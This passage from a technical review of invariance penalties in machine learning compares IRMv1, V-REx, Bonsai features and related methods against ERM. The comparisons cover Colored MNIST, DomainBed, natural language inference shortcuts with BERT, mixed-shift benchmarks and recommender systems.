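The middle row shows the clearest gain, because the first row's results varied widely over only three runs. In the last row, no method recovers the causal weights better than setting them to zero would. The comparison may understate IRMv1's performance, because the search for λ covered only 1 and 10 and used data from the training environments to choose between them.

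With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, v-IRMv1 raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On three other image datasets, its differences from IRMv1 were within the variation between runs. The new penalty does not rule out memorisation. It squares each example's derivative before averaging, so it too is almost zero for a network with large margins, while it is 0.23 for the correct shape-only predictor. The gain on Colored MNIST therefore probably comes from how the penalty changes training, not from a better minimum.

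### Features the network has not learned

An invariance penalty can change how much a network relies on a feature, but it does little to make the network learn a new one. Networks learn new features mainly by minimising the risk, whose gradient also vanishes once the network fits its data. A network that learns colour and then memorises the exceptions may therefore never learn enough about shape for the penalty to shift its reliance from colour to shape.

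*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses this step mathematically. If training starts from random weights with a heavy IRMv1 penalty, the network in its model learns neither invariant nor spurious features, however many environments there are. After enough ERM pretraining, IRMv1 strengthens the invariant features the network has already learned and weakens the spurious ones, which helps explain why penalty annealing works. Longer pretraining is better in this analysis, but in practice the network can eventually memorise its training data, leaving little penalty.

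The Bonsai method of Zhang and colleagues separates the two tasks by building a rich set of features before applying any penalty. Each network that contributes features stops training when it begins to overfit, as measured on validation data. The next table compares test accuracy on Colored MNIST with the whole network adjusted in the final training and with the features frozen.

| Method | After ERM pretraining | Bonsai features, trained further | Bonsai features, frozen |
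|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| IGA | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| CLOvE | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

With frozen features, all four penalties work about equally well, including IGA, which failed after ordinary pretraining. Freezing leaves only a few hundred weights to train, too few to memorise 50,000 noisy labels, so the penalty keeps its effect. But ERM reaches only 35.6% on the same frozen features, so on this dataset the model still needs the penalty to rely on shape, even when the features already capture it.

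Bonsai does not rely on the second feature it finds being the right one. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label better than colour. The accuracy of a method designed to find the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on this version, while IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features reached 80.3%.

Results on tumour images from several hospitals were different. The table shows accuracy on images from a hospital not used in training, with hyperparameters chosen on data from the training hospitals.

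| Features | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or pretraining | 66.6% ± 9.8 | 68.6% ± 6.8 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 78.0% ± 2.1 |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 72.7% ± 5.5 |

Two rounds of feature discovery raised accuracy by about ten points and made it much less variable. Freezing alone does not explain the gain, since IRMv1 on frozen ERM features reached only 69.6%. A third round added weaker features and lost half of the gain. IRMv1 did no better than ERM in either Bonsai row, so on these images the improvement came from the richer features and not from the invariance penalty.

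## Results on benchmarks and natural data

Larger comparisons on natural data mostly agree with the result on tumour images. The penalty helps much more reliably when researchers add the spurious feature themselves than when they use unmodified data.

### DomainBed

DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, covers seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita, which contains camera-trap images. Each environment in Rotated MNIST is a different angle of rotation. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are styles of picture. A dataset's score is the average accuracy over its test environments.

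The ERM baseline is unusually strong. For the five datasets without digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger network than in most earlier work, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images. ERM then beat the best published results they had found on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to special methods may therefore have come from comparison with weak baselines.

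Random recolouring also partly serves the purpose of an invariance penalty, because a network that sees the same object in many tints cannot rely much on tint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features. If a user can identify the spurious feature and alter it in the images, doing so is simpler than tuning a penalty.

In the next table, the 2020 columns come from the first release of DomainBed, with models selected on validation data from the training environments. The 2022 columns come from Ramé and colleagues, with oracle selection. Each figure is a mean over three repetitions with its standard error. The standard errors of the averages assume that the errors on different datasets are independent.

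| Accuracy (%) | ERM, 2020 | IRM, 2020 | ERM, 2022 | IRM, 2022 | V-REx, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 97.9 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 84.5 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 0.6 |
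| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 63.0 ± 2.7 | 65.7 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.7 | 51.4 ± 0.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 41.3 ± 0.1 | 28.0 ± 5.1 | 30.1 ± 3.7 |
| Average of all seven | 67.0 ± 0.1 | 66.0 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 0.1 | 66.9 ± 0.9 | 68.2 ± 0.6 |
| Average without the digits | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.2 | 62.5 ± 0.8 |

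Neither penalty beats ERM on average. In the 2020 results, most of IRM's one-point deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 71.3% and IRM 71.1%. DomainNet has 345 classes, and Choe and colleagues had already found on coloured digits that the IRMv1 penalty works less well with more classes. This may partly explain the deficit, though other methods also did badly on DomainNet.

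Oracle selection helps the penalties only on Colored MNIST, where IRM gains 9.9 points over ERM and V-REx gains 9.2. Excluding the digit data, IRM is 4.4 points behind ERM and V-REx is 2.5 behind, even though oracle selection uses labels from the test environment. The difficulty of choosing λ without test labels therefore does not fully explain the lack of a gain on the other datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods in the 2021 version of their study, and none beat ERM by more than one point on average. Ramé and colleagues later reported that Fishr, their penalty on gradient variances, averaged 70.8% against 68.7% for ERM. Most of that gain again comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets the difference averages 0.6 points, though Fishr was the only method in their comparison to score higher than ERM on all five datasets without digits.

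Ramé and colleagues also cite WILDS as a second benchmark on which IRM did not improve on ERM when researchers restricted the hyperparameter search.

The choice of optimiser probably does not explain these results. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained more than 20,000 models on DomainBed, on a test with swapped backgrounds, and on text data from WILDS. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam gave lower out-of-domain accuracy than simpler ones on 10 of 12 tasks. The pattern was similar for ERM and IRM, so changing the optimiser would probably help both.

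These scores are dated, since ResNet-50 is small by current standards and training methods have changed. They show how the penalties compared with a good baseline at the time, but are weak evidence of how large the difference would be with a current model.

### What a tie with ERM can show

Naganuma and colleagues point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the distribution of the label given the full image stays the same across environments. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog look different but have the same label. Researchers call this a diversity shift, as opposed to a correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes.

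The shift in PACS is a form of covariate shift, under which IRM has no advantage over ERM if the network is flexible and the data are unlimited. The theory therefore predicts a tie between them on PACS, and such a tie does not test IRM's central claim, which concerns correlation shifts.

However, real training sets are finite, so a network may still learn to use the background, as in the cow example. Suppose 90% of the pictures from one camera trap show deer and only 10% of those from another do. The background then helps predict "deer" in the training data, and its relation to the label differs between cameras, even though the full image always determines the label. A penalty could detect a network that relied on the background.

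Terra Incognita is a more relevant test than PACS, but its results conflict. IRM was 0.7 points ahead of ERM in the 2020 results, which is within the margin of error, and 2.5 points behind in the 2022 results. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues on camera-trap images, IRM was almost five points ahead. If the penalty does help on these images, the benefit depends on training details that nobody has identified.

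Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether these are the right datasets. Someone who needs to classify cartoons could label a few, so learning from photographs alone is a rather artificial task. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. In later work on benchmark design, Salaudeen and colleagues make a related point about the shifts under which invariance can help at all.

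These arguments limit what we can conclude about the theory from a tie in accuracy. They are less useful to a practitioner whose data resemble PACS or DomainNet, because on such data IRM adds a hyperparameter without improving accuracy.

### Natural language inference

Testing the central claim on natural data requires a spurious feature whose relation to the label changes. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov looked for one in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

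Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. Negation words in the hypothesis often occur with the contradiction label, because people who write contradictory sentences tend to add "not". Words that appear in both sentences often occur with the entailment label. A model can use either clue to predict the label without comparing what the sentences mean.

Dranker and colleagues measure such a clue by its strength, the share of examples containing the clue in which it points to the right label, and its prevalence, the share of all examples that contain it. They ran three experiments, each closer to real data than the last, and each time trained on two environments that differed in the clue's strength.

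Dranker and colleagues' first experiment used synthetic data similar to Colored MNIST, but with letters. The premise and the hypothesis were each a single letter, "a" or "b", and the label was entailment if they matched. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, then added a third letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the third letter always disagreed with the label, and the labels had no noise. ERM was 85.3% accurate in training and 0% in the test, while IRM was 75.4% accurate in training and 100% in the test, as the theory predicts.

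The second experiment used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and real sentences from SNLI, a large inference dataset. Dranker and colleagues put one of three artificial tokens, each representing a label, at the start of every hypothesis. The token matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained the reference model in the next table on the same sentences without the tokens.

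| Share of test tokens that are right | ERM | IRM | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33%, no better than chance | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

IRM reduces the reliance on the token but does not remove it. When the tokens are always wrong, it closes a little under half of the gap between ERM and the reference model. ERM also does far better here than on the artificial letters, because the meaning of the sentences predicts the label about 90% of the time and the token only 80%. Minimising the training error therefore already favours learning the meaning, which leaves less for the penalty to correct.

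### From artificial tokens to real shortcuts

In the third experiment, Dranker and colleagues left the sentences unchanged and built environments around the shortcuts already in them. They first trained a model limited to the shortcut. For the negation clue and similar patterns, this was a BERT model given the hypothesis without the premise. For word overlap, it was a small network that used hand-designed measures of overlap.

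Dranker and colleagues used the limited model's predictions to sort the examples into three groups. An example counted as unbiased if the model gave all labels similar probabilities. If the model was fairly confident, the example counted as aligned with the shortcut when the prediction was right and misaligned when it was wrong. They then sampled two training environments, one in which 70% of the biased examples were aligned and one in which 90% were.

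The table gives the mean and standard deviation over random seeds. The overlap scores come from MNLI, another inference dataset. They are F1 scores, which combine the errors on each class and suit unbalanced data.

| Shortcut and method | Unbiased | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone, ERM | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 62.6 ± 1.2 |
| Hypothesis alone, IRM | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 2.9 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
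| Word overlap, ERM | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| Word overlap, IRM | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

On misaligned examples, IRM gains 2.5 points for the first shortcut and 1.5 for the second, but the second gain is small compared with the variation between seeds. For the first shortcut, IRM also loses 6.0 points on aligned examples. Its average accuracy on examples that contain this shortcut is therefore higher only if more than about 71% of them are misaligned, compared with 20% in the training data.

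Scores on misaligned examples are also low because some of these examples are hard. Human annotators agreed much less about them, so no method could be expected to reach 90%.

These shortcuts occurred naturally, but the experimental setup still favoured IRM considerably. Dranker and colleagues knew which shortcut they wanted to remove and made its strength differ by 20 points between the environments. A user who collected text from two websites could not be sure that a shortcut's strength differed between them.

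The trained models were also evaluated on two outside datasets. HANS tests whether a model mistakes shared words for entailment, and RevisedPremises contains premises that people rewrote so that the label changes. IRM did worse than ERM on HANS and about the same on RevisedPremises. The overlap results suggest a reason for the worse result on HANS. IRM had improved on sentence pairs that share few words but do entail each other, and had become slightly worse on pairs that share many words without entailment, which HANS is designed to test.

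### When the benefit appears

Dranker and colleagues then varied the strength of the clue, its prevalence and the amount of data, one at a time, and measured performance on misaligned examples.

IRM did better relative to ERM as the shortcut became more reliable in training. With artificial tokens, ERM got worse while IRM stayed roughly level. With real shortcuts, both got worse, but most IRM runs declined less and ended well ahead of ERM.

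IRM also did better when the clue was more common. With artificial tokens, IRM outperformed ERM only when a large share of the examples contained one. The form of the penalty may explain this, because only examples with the clue make the average derivative differ between environments. If half of the examples contain it, the difference is half as large as when all of them do, and its square is a quarter as large. The clue from the hypothesis appeared in 82% of the examples and the overlap clue in 52%, which may be one reason IRM did better on the first.

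More data helped IRM with the two real shortcuts, the hypothesis shortcut and word overlap. ERM was better for both on small samples. IRM beat ERM at several sample sizes for the hypothesis shortcut, but only at the largest, about 245,000 examples, for word overlap. With artificial tokens, however, IRM matched or beat ERM at every size, and its lead seemed to shrink as the data grew.

When the training sets were smaller, some IRM runs collapsed to accuracy close to guessing on both training and validation data. A user can detect and discard such a run without any test data. Dranker and colleagues kept these runs in their results, so their plots show both how often the method fails and how well it does when it succeeds.

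BERT is far smaller than current language models, which are no longer usually fine-tuned on a single task, so the study gives little guidance on how large the effect would be today. The conditions found in the study are more likely to still apply, because they follow largely from how the penalty works.

### Mixed shifts in 2026

More recent tests combine a correlation shift with a diversity shift. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on such data, including ERM and IRM. The paper's method, ECTR, trains a second network to give more weight to difficult examples within each environment, and uses these weights in both the risk and the invariance penalty.

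Three of their datasets allow a direct comparison:

- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise a smile. Wang and colleagues selected the data so that smiling went with gender.
- **Adult** contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test covers four groups by race and sex, of which only two are in the training data.
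- **House Price** trains on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tests on houses built later in the century.

The table gives the average result over the test environments or groups, followed by the result for the worst one. For house prices, the measure is squared error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | ECTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.6% / 47.1% | 75.2% / 72.2% | 76.8% / 73.6% |
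| Adult | 81.2% / 78.5% | 81.3% / 78.8% | 83.5% / 81.3% |
| House Price | 0.466 / 0.642 | 0.483 / 0.657 | 0.396 / 0.546 |

IRM's advantage over ERM in the worst environment is 25 points on CelebA, where the researchers constructed the correlation, and close to zero on the other two datasets. The CelebA comparison also favours IRM because gender served as the environment label, which gave IRM direct information about the spurious feature that ERM did not use. All results are means over three runs, and the differences on the other two datasets are within the variation between runs.

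In a separate set of five runs, V-REx reached 60.1% accuracy in the worst environment of CelebA and had a squared error of 0.732 in the worst environment of House Price. The conditions were not identical to those of the IRM runs, but these results don't suggest that V-REx succeeds where IRM fails.

Wang and colleagues also randomly reassigned examples to environments, a control that most earlier comparisons lack. On Adult, a version of IRM with a total-variation penalty was 80.9% accurate on the worst group with either the true or the reassigned environments, and ECTR's accuracy barely changed. ECTR's advantage on Adult therefore probably comes from the extra weight on difficult examples, since the advantage does not depend on comparing the right environments.

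On House Price the environments did matter. Shuffling the decades raised the average squared error of the total-variation version from 0.473 to 0.790. But even with the true decades, it showed no clear gain over ERM, which has no penalty and ignores the decades, and which had an error of 0.466 in the three-run comparison.

Shuffling the environment labels takes only a few extra training runs. If accuracy stays the same after shuffling, any gain over ERM does not come from differences between environments.

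### Recommendation

*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds an invariance penalty to a system that predicts purchases in online shops. It treats each type of customer behaviour, such as viewing a product, putting it in the basket or buying it, as a separate environment. Views are plentiful but reveal little about what a customer wants, while purchases are rarer and more informative.

One study compared a recommender system without an invariance penalty with three versions that had one, using data from the Chinese shops Taobao, TMall and Beibei. The score is the share of customers whose top ten recommendations include the product to be predicted.

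| Penalty | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| IRMv1 | 14.6% | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| "IRM-V2" | 13.9% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| V-REx | 14.6% | 15.5% | 9.2% |

V-REx raises the score by 6% to 14% in relative terms, and IRMv1 by 4% to 10%. These are some of the better results for invariance penalties on unaltered data. The version called "IRM-V2" is not the IRMv2 of Khezeli and colleagues, and its penalty as written is the same as IRMv1's. Yet it does worse than IRMv1 in all three shops and worse than no penalty on TMall. Differences of this size between such similar formulas suggest that implementation or tuning also affects the ranking.

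Cai and colleagues hold out each customer's latest interaction for testing. The customers and the shop are the same as in training, and the training data also includes purchases, so the test doesn't measure generalisation to a new environment. The penalty may help by preventing the millions of views from dominating what the system learns, which wouldn't require identifying any causal feature. Another part of the system, which pulls a customer's representations for different behaviours closer together, contributed more. Removing it lowered the score by 26% to 30%, compared with 6% to 12% for removing the V-REx penalty.

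The TMall results also show that an environment with very little data can lower the score. The dataset has 1.8 million views but only 1,996 additions to the basket, and 0.12% of purchases have a matching basket addition. The variance penalty still gives views and basket additions equal weight. When Cai and colleagues dropped the basket data, the score rose from 15.5% to 19.0%, a larger gain than the penalty had brought.
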